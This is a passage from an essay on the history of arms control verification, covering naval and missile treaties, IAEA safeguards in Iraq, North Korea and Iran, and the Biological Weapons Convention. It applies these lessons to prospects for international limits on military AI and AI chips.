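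Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in arms control between the world wars. In the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of a new one soon. Limits on aircraft and armies were harder to check, because aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work and conscription could turn civilians into soldiers. France insisted on inspections, but Britain opposed them, partly to hide from other countries, including France, how low its stocks of war material had run. The powers reached no agreement on air or land forces.

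Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty needed inspectors because these missiles moved on mobile launchers and satellites could easily lose track of them. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", until officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman describe a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked much alike. The Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was an SS-20 without revealing the design of the SS-25.

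The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that money better inspections would have saved. The governments' motives are also uncertain, especially on the Soviet side, where few internal records are available. A government that does not want a treaty can use an objection to inspections as an excuse. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have accepted themselves, expecting Moscow to refuse and look bad.

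### Distinguishability and integration

Dual-use technologies differ in how much monitoring they need and how much inspectors would see. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses distinguishability to describe the first difference and integration to describe the second.

Distinguishability, or how easily a technology's military and civilian versions can be told apart, can be judged by four attributes. The most obvious is physical difference. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while some lethal microbes also have peaceful uses. The other three are whether both versions come from the same equipment and production methods, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable way, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany faced some 7,000 factories, many of which could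 make both civilian and military goods. One firm produced artillery while appearing to work on railways.

Integration has two attributes, pervasiveness and marginal cost. Pervasiveness is the range of military and civilian tasks that a technology performs. Marginal cost is the price of each additional unit, which matters because cheap technologies spread more widely. Inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory was not secretly making armed drones would also see how many drones the country could build in a war, and they might learn trade secrets about power systems. Inspecting a uranium enrichment plant reveals much less about the rest of a country's armed forces or economy.

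Vaynman and Volpe weigh the attributes and rate each technology high or low on both measures, which gives four predictions.

| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Prediction | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Best prospects: monitoring is easy and reveals little | 2 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Modest prospects: a treaty needs intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them | 6 |
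| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or on tightly limited inspections | 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Worst prospects, or a "dead zone": inspections are both necessary and too revealing | 5 |

The test of these predictions covered every technology that modern states have turned into a distinct weapon or weapon platform, 24 in total. Rockets, space systems, biotechnology, firearms and drones each count twice because they changed so much, which makes 29 episodes.

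The five episodes in the dead zone are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space systems since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification. Both episodes with the best prospects, long-range rockets since 1970 and space systems before 1970, produced treaties.

Of the six narrow but hard-to-distinguish technologies, states agreed on limits for nuclear technology, chemical weapons and early biological weapons, but not for early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe count early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral evidence because states had other reasons not to want limits.

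Of the 16 widely used but recognisable technologies, eight, including warships, machine guns and laser weapons, were covered by agreements without inspections or other cooperative monitoring. Seven, including aircraft and artillery, were covered by agreements that restricted inspections. The Korean armistice, for instance, let inspectors count weapons only at certain ports of entry. (Air defence and submarines appear in both groups.) For the other three, airships, railway guns and torpedoes, victors imposed the limits on defeated countries, so these cases provide little evidence of what rivals would accept voluntarily.

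This is a fairly good fit, but Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves, and they knew which technologies had treaties. Some results also depend on where they drew the lines between technologies. For example, motor vehicles are in the dead zone, while armoured vehicles count as a separate technology that is easy to recognise. They also set aside other influences, such as the balance of power and domestic politics, to try to isolate the effect of technology. Their case histories therefore matter more than the totals, because they show whether negotiators worried about telling civilian and military uses apart.

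### Rockets and anti-satellite weapons

Long-range rockets became easier to limit over time. At first, the rockets that carried satellites were nearly the same as those that carried warheads. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on a modified intercontinental missile, and NASA put its early Mercury capsules into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. In December 1962, US intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. American satellites could find the sites, but it was difficult to tell which programme a rocket belonged to.

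In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Both countries could have kept launching spacecraft, but they would have had to declare the factories that made missiles and space boosters, announce every launch and let observers examine the rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials had doubts too, privately worrying that inspectors might learn sensitive details of US warheads.

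The designs of military missiles and space rockets then diverged. Armies moved their missiles into hardened silos and later onto mobile launchers, and increasingly used solid fuel, which let crews fire at short notice. Space rockets became larger, mostly kept liquid fuel and spent days on well-known launch pads while crews prepared them. By 1971 US intelligence could easily tell the Soviet missile and space programmes apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) on their first limits on strategic missiles.

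Coe and Vaynman examine the same two negotiations and attribute the later agreement to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 intelligence estimate relied on visible differences between the rockets and had little to do with better satellites. Both explanations could be right, since a silo is easy to recognise only if a satellite can photograph it. Negotiators also switched from limiting missiles to limiting silos and submarines, which satellites could count. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, but by the 1970s it had caught up. Comparing only these two negotiations isn't enough to separate these causes.

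In the 1960s, most satellites did one job, and an analyst could often tell what a satellite did from its orbit and radio signals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials believed their own intelligence would detect any serious violation. The ban was also easy to accept because missiles on the ground could deliver warheads more cheaply.

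By the time the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, spacecraft could do much more. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the planned US Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian but struggled to prove was so. Armed forces and businesses had also come to depend on satellites, so inspections would have revealed far more than in the 1960s. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that the necessary inspections could expose sensitive information about American space systems. Talks failed in the late 1970s and twice more in the 1980s.

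Bad relations alone do not explain the first failure, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second agreement on missiles, SALT II, in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress. The later failures are harder to interpret because the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences, some of them in space, and so had another reason to avoid limits there. Verification was probably a real difficulty as well as a convenient objection.

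Some civilian space technology is still hard to distinguish from weapons. In 2018 a British spacecraft tested a net and a harpoon for removing debris from orbit, and similar equipment could disable a working satellite. Space rockets may also become harder to distinguish from missiles again. Iran has launched a satellite from a mobile launcher and tested a solid-fuel rocket for its space programme.

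### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone. Any sign that an AI system is military is likely to be deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But armed forces and companies will use AI for so many purposes that even limited access could reveal secrets about other weapons or products. They conclude that states will not be able to agree on international controls on military AI, even once its effects are better understood.

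Their data do not show whether states could limit AI chips. They counted only weapons and weapon platforms, and excluded means of production and components such as microprocessors. In the appendix they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, which would put both in the dead zone. But they left such technologies out because states had little to gain from limiting them and had not seriously tried, so counting the absence of treaties would have made their theory look stronger than it is. Governments that fear advanced AI may have much more to gain from limiting chips than any government has had before.

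A treaty could also avoid the question of which uses are military by limiting civilian uses too. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles between the wars. Nobody would have had to distinguish army trucks from delivery vans, but the economy would have lost the benefits of motor vehicles. Their model does not cover such bargains. Scher and colleagues take this approach in their proposed AI agreement, which would limit the scale of all training, whatever its purpose. This would make violations easier to define but sacrifice some civilian benefits, though probably far fewer than a ban on vehicles would have.

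It would still risk exposing secrets, because inspectors in a data centre might learn about a company's models or a government's military work. Researchers are trying to design technical checks that would reveal only whether a data centre was keeping to a limit, much as the INF sensor was meant to identify one type of missile. If they succeed, AI could become easier to limit even while it remains just as widely used. The forecast is therefore better read as a description of the obstacles to a treaty than as proof that one is impossible.

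Vaynman and Volpe recommend that states regulate behaviour when they cannot limit capabilities. The missile treaties did this in space. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification, which many people read as a ban on attacking reconnaissance satellites, but both could still own weapons that could attack them. Such a rule requires states to observe each other's actions, but they have less need to know which capabilities the others possess.

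Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that when a treaty restricts behaviour rather than capability, other states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack that shuts down a port for a day, provided the victim can tell who was responsible. A later penalty would be little help against an engineered pandemic or an AI system that had escaped human control, because it could not undo the harm. Rules on behaviour would also do little to stop a government from using AI against its own citizens, since other governments might never find out or might have little reason to act. Such rules are easier to agree on than limits on capability, but they offer little protection against several of the dangers that make people want to control AI.

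### When rivals become willing to agree

Even where monitoring is possible, rivals may go decades without a treaty and then sign one within months. Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. *Enemies in Agreement* argues that these agreements become more likely when domestic political upheaval makes a country harder to predict. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests can have this effect. The change doesn't have to bring in someone friendlier, as long as it makes other governments less sure of their assumptions about the country.

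Uncertainty can lead states to an agreement in two ways. States that trusted each other may have restrained themselves without a formal treaty. When one of them becomes less predictable, they hedge by writing the arrangement down and adding light monitoring, such as regular reports. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement. When they become less sure that the other side would cheat, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intensive inspections.

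To see why the inspections matter, suppose a state gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies and, with thorough inspections, loses 5 if the rival cheats. If the state thinks the chance of cheating is 90 percent, it expects to lose 3.5 and stays out. If a change of leader lowers its estimate to 50 percent, it expects to gain 2.5. Without inspections, it might lose 30 if the rival cheats, and it would expect to lose 10 even at the lower estimate.

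Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what the Iran-Contra scandal and Republican losses in the 1986 elections meant for American policy. Neither side trusted the other when they signed the treaty that December. This fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation of the same treaty, since doubt could have made both governments willing to risk an agreement while the narrower inspections made the risk acceptable. But most political upheavals must pass without producing an agreement, since upheavals are common and agreements are rare.

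Vaynman's argument also gives less reason to expect treaties on technologies in the dead zone. The United States and China each expect the other to seek an advantage, so an agreement between them would need intensive inspections, which are hardest to accept for technologies like AI. A change of leadership in either country could make an AI treaty more attractive, but probably only if someone had already designed inspections that both governments could accept.

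## Nuclear technology: international ownership, inspections and what they missed

Governments have been trying to design acceptable inspections for nuclear technology since 1946, when the United States proposed that an international body should own the dangerous parts of it. After that proposal failed, they let each state own its plants and sent international inspectors to check them. The history since then shows what inspectors can find, what they miss and who decides what happens next. But it is only one case, and one that favours inspection because the material for a bomb is so hard to make. It also cannot show how many states would have built bombs without inspections.

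### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In January 1946 US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority. Another was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. The consultants spent more than seven weeks on the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

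Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by trying to design an inspection system, but in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* they concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Peaceful and military work share most of the steps from the mine to the bomb, so if states owned the plants, only their good faith would prevent them from switching to weapons. Inspectors would have to watch every stage and every route between stages. They would also need to know as much about the work as the people doing it, because they would struggle to search for a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

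The human problems worried the consultants even more. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Others would have to keep track of where scientists worked. The experts who could do this dreary police work well would not want it. Every visit would also imply that the host government might be lying. Some officials would obstruct, threaten or bribe inspectors, and others would be accused of doing so. Each state would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

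They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It would also be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. The main advantage was that inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions. When states may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out where the ore is going. Under the proposal, any mine the authority did not own would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore, so other states would get a clear warning early enough to respond.

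Ownership was also meant to solve the staffing problem, because an agency that built reactors would attract good scientists and keep up with new methods. The consultants gave the example of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. They thought enrichment plants would probably always be like this but warned that it was not a law of nature. Centrifuges later made enrichment compact enough for Iran to put a plant inside a mountain.

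States and companies would have kept the activities that the consultants considered safe, such as medical use of radioactive materials, small research reactors and some power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with isotopes that make it unsuitable for bombs. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such power reactor into a few weapons. Denaturing was one of the weaker parts of the plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department press release issued less than two weeks after the plan was published, reported that public discussion had raised questions about denaturing and that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had called scientists together to study it. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can explode, but weapon designers later found that they could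 use plutonium from ordinary power reactors.

The plan also required a great deal of the United States, then the only country with the bomb. In the report's closing part, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants accepted that international control would end the American monopoly sooner, but they expected it to end anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. It added that the United States would not have to stop making bombs at the outset.

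Barnard and colleagues recognised that international control depended on atomic energy requiring uranium. They wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Proposals to control AI through chips similarly depend on chips staying hard to make.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. The consultants had relied on early warning and left the response to governments. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto that punishment. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Acheson thought the veto demand was a mistake because it gave the Soviet Union an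 easy reason to refuse.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. Under the American plan, mines and plants on Soviet territory would have belonged to an authority in which the United States could expect a friendly majority. The authority's staff would have seen much of a country that relied on secrecy for protection against American bombers. The Soviet Union would also have had to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs. Stalin had another motive for resisting the plan, because he had already ordered a Soviet bomb.

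At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Baruch's changes made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but Stalin would probably have rejected the original plan as well, since it would have left the United States as the only country that had ever built a bomb. The episode shows that the capacity to control a technology is of little use if the most powerful states won't hand over control. It provides no evidence about whether an international body could have run nuclear plants well, because no state gave up its plants.

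### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and plutonium to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. The proposal led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957, but governments gave it little material. Suppliers mostly sold reactors and fuel directly to other countries, which promised to use them peacefully and sometimes accepted inspections. A promise of peaceful use did not stop India from using a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

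The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, turned this exchange into a general bargain. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many members complain that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

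Under the treaty, a member may build an enrichment plant if it declares the plant and admits inspectors, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 thought would fail. This arrangement also splits control. The state owns the material and the IAEA checks it. If the agency's board of 35 governments finds a violation, it can report the state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

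In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies, pressure on particular governments and the high cost of a bomb programme. Researchers can't separate the effects of these causes because there is only one history to study.

### How safeguards work

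IAEA safeguards work much like a financial audit. A government describes the design of each plant, declares how much nuclear material it holds and reports what enters and leaves. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, cameras watch the storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't have to measure everything inside again.

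The IAEA plans its work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. For material that is almost ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect a loss of this size within about a month.

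Suppose a plant handles highly enriched uranium, and inspectors draw up its accounts for one year.

| Entry | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 120 |
| Received | + 60 |
| Shipped | − 70 |
| Expected stock at the end of the year | 110 |
| Measured stock at the end of the year | 108 |
| Material unaccounted for | 2 |

The missing 2 kg might be in the pipes or the waste, or someone might have stolen it. Inspectors compare the gap with the measurement error they would expect. If the combined measurements have a standard error of 1.2 kg, a gap of at least 2 kg would appear about one year in twenty even if nobody had taken anything. Such a gap would justify more questions but not an accusation. If 2 kg went missing every year, the inspectors would have much better evidence of theft, because random measurement errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out.

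Accounting becomes harder as plants grow. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there also need cameras, seals and continuous monitoring, and often have to be on site all the time. Even perfect accounts cover only the material a government has declared.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq was an NPT member in good standing until 1991. Inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb elsewhere on the same site and at several others. Routine inspections covered only the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, so the inspectors never entered the buildings where this work was done.

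After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA and a new UN commission the right to go anywhere in the country and destroy what they found. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large parts of calutrons while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Calutrons use magnets to separate uranium-235 from the slightly heavier uranium-238. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb, then largely abandoned them because they wasted so much electricity, and few foreign experts had expected anyone to use them again. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would miss a method they had never heard of, but Iraq's program showed that they could also miss an old method that experts had dismissed.

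Iraq had also planned to misuse the declared fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract enough highly enriched uranium from the fuel for one bomb, hoping to finish before inspectors could report it. The war interrupted this work, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The inspectors' records of the fuel had been correct, but they visited only every six months and might have detected its diversion too late.

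The searches in Iraq after 1991 succeeded because inspectors had wide powers, technical experts and leads from foreign intelligence services. They had those powers because Iraq had lost a war, so the episode is weak evidence of what a state would accept voluntarily.

### Proving that a programme has ended

South Africa also gave up a secret programme at about this time, and convinced inspectors that it had done so. It had built six bombs and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled, and the country joined the NPT in 1991 but did not publicly admit that it had built the bombs until March 1993. Engineers had taken them apart and destroyed many of the design documents before any inspector arrived, so the IAEA had to reconstruct the programme's history.

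Inspectors could still measure the uranium from South Africa's bombs, and the enrichment plant had kept detailed operating records. An early calculation left some uranium-235 apparently unaccounted for, and inspectors had to work through years of those records before they judged the declared total to be consistent. The government let them visit other places they asked to see, including the shafts it had drilled for nuclear tests, and interview people who had worked on the bombs. The IAEA found no sign that the declaration was incomplete or that the programme had continued. South Africa's leaders wanted to be believed, because they were trying to end the country's isolation and no longer saw much use for the bombs, but they could not have proved their case without the uranium and the records.

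Iraq was much worse at accounting for the weapons it had destroyed. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed large parts of its chemical and biological arsenal and many missiles, with no inspectors present, and kept incomplete records. When the UN later asked what had happened to particular weapons, Iraqi officials often had no convincing evidence. A common explanation after the 2003 war was that Saddam had deliberately encouraged doubt to frighten Iran. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi records and interviews to argue that the regime's strategy was less clear than this explanation implies.

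A government that has stopped cheating faces a dilemma over how much of its past to reveal. Full disclosure may bring punishment for old violations, and each admission proves that its earlier declarations were false. If it holds something back, inspectors may find it and conclude that there is more. Iraqi leaders disagreed about which was worse and had little confidence that honesty would end the sanctions. The disclosures that followed Hussein Kamel's defection brought the record closer to the truth but made inspectors more suspicious.

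Braut-Hegghammer also finds that Saddam's government could not reliably make its own people cooperate. Officials had learned to hide things and feared punishment for revealing too much. When orders changed, some doubted that their superiors meant the new ones, while others concealed their own failures or kept documents that might be useful later. Even though Saddam could have any of them killed, he could not easily get accurate information from them. Inspectors who met a nervous guard or found that a file was missing couldn't tell whether the government had ordered the obstruction.

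Some of the concealment was deliberate. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, dug up centrifuge parts and drawings from a Baghdad garden in 2003 and said the regime had ordered him to hide them. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq also resisted the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned in its attempts to organise Saddam's overthrow. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Less threatening inspectors would have made Iraq less reluctant to open up fully, but on Braut-Hegghammer's account it might still have failed to convince anyone.

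The inspectors had a good record by the end. They left Iraq in 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain led an invasion less than two weeks later, and American-led searches then confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991. The IAEA had the skill to assess the programme correctly but no say in how governments used its findings.

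### The Additional Protocol

Iraq's success in hiding its nuclear weapons programme before 1991 led the IAEA to change its rules. Governments had been required to describe a new plant only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, which gave them time to build one in secret. From 1992 the agency asked for the design as soon as they decided to build. In 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, under which a state also declares its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces with cloths to collect particles too small to see. A few particles of highly enriched uranium in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel can reveal undeclared activity.

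The protocol makes inspectors more likely to find evidence of a hidden programme, but each state decides whether to accept it. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* describes a proposed agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia that lacks the protocol. The agreement would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites. Such fast access would help to protect declared material, but it would not have led inspectors to Iraq's calutrons.

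### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors took samples from the separation plant and its waste. Americium slowly builds up in plutonium after it is separated, so the amount present shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations over several years, which meant that North Korea might be hiding much more plutonium.

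American satellite pictures showed two sites in North Korea that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to see them, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor, but a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in South Korea. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange fuel oil and new reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production, which IAEA inspectors monitored. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

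North Korea's case was close to the opposite of Iraq's before 1991. Inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration within months, through chemical analysis that it seems not to have anticipated, but no government found a response that was both safe and effective. The freeze held back the plutonium programme for eight years, but North Korea kept its reactor and spent fuel, so it could restart the programme once the inspectors had gone.

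According to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), the IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite pictures and public sources. These showed a new extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon being built between mid-September and late October 2026. The agency can tell from such pictures that North Korea is expanding its programme, but it cannot measure how much enriched uranium the plant produces.

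### Iran in late 2026

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The 1946 plan would have made such a plant illegal for any state. Under the NPT it was legal if Iran declared it properly and used it peacefully, so governments have argued about Iran's intentions ever since. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and unusually close monitoring in a deal with six powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

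On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA (2025) told its board that November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but Iran kept them away from the bombed ones. The United States and Israel began another campaign on 28 February 2026. Since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent and is one of the country's least worrying nuclear sites.

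The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the bombing began in June 2025. That is at most about 265 kg of uranium-235 (0.6 × 440.9), or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the uranium, and the unverified part contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The agency now says it cannot provide any information about the stockpile's size, composition or location.

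Inspectors should check uranium enriched to 60 percent every month, but by November 2026 they had not verified Iran's stockpile for 17 months. The Arms Control Association thinks the stockpile probably survived the strikes of June 2025 (*IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Much of it may be in tunnels at Isfahan, where the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic on satellite images in February 2026 but could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing started, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day. The IAEA has admitted that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

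Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack again. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and demanded that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 29 November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the agency must also condemn the attacks before inspections can resume (Rahman, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, 2026). Western governments reject these arguments, and on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

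Iran's fear that inspectors' findings could help someone choose targets is reasonable, since two nuclear-armed states have bombed it twice. But that fear doesn't explain why Iran restricted access in 2021, four years before the first strikes. The IAEA insists that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but it has no means of forcing Iran to admit inspectors. Money is not the main obstacle. The IAEA (2025) estimated that applying the Additional Protocol in Iran and monitoring the 2015 deal would cost €10.4 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the bombing cost.

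The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which inspectors could never have done, but they also ended most of the monitoring. If Iran readmits the inspectors, they will have to find the uranium, some of which may be under rubble or in damaged containers, and compare the amount with figures from June 2025. If they could not find 25 kg of uranium-235, enough for a weapon, Iran might have lost it in the bombing or hidden it, and even an honest Iranian government might be unable to prove which.

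## Biological and chemical weapons: a treaty without inspectors and a treaty with them

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check whether any is missing. Weighing doesn't work for bacteria, because a sample too small to notice can grow into a large stock, and the owner can destroy that stock before inspectors arrive. Chemical weapons are easier to find because an army needs tonnes of them, but many ordinary chemical plants could make them.

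The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of both kinds of weapon but let states keep making them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Two later treaties banned the weapons themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1997 with inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both treaties cover technologies that ordinary industry uses, so comparing them gives some idea of what inspectors add.

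### A ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins whose type or amount they cannot justify by medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up equipment designed to deliver such agents as weapons. The ban covers even agents that nobody has discovered yet. But a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the treaty sets no limit in grams, so an outsider has to judge what the laboratory intends. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may have a veto.

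Negotiators deliberately left verification out of the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Vaynman and Volpe, on-site inspections would have been too intrusive for the Soviet Union to accept. The United States was willing to forgo inspections because President Nixon had already ended its offensive programme in 1969. American officials saw little military value in biological weapons and assumed Soviet leaders would have little reason to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe think the United States might never have accepted the treaty if it had understood Soviet intentions better.

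They also give weight to biotechnology companies, which did not want inspectors near their trade secrets. This objection explains the later failures better than it explains why the original treaty left out inspections. When the treaty opened for signature in 1972, there was hardly a biotechnology industry to object, because scientists did not publish the technique that made genetic engineering practical until the following year.

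### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the treaty, even though it was one of the three depositaries, the states that keep the treaty's official documents. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, whose official purpose was to make vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat did make some, but its secret task was to develop biological weapons for the armed forces. Ken Alibek, its deputy director until 1992, later estimated that it had about 30,000 staff, roughly half the total in the Soviet programme. Historians dispute some of Alibek's other claims, but they agree that tens of thousands of people took part. Biopreparat relied less on stockpiles than on factories that could start mass production if war seemed likely, so a visitor in peacetime might have found no weapons.

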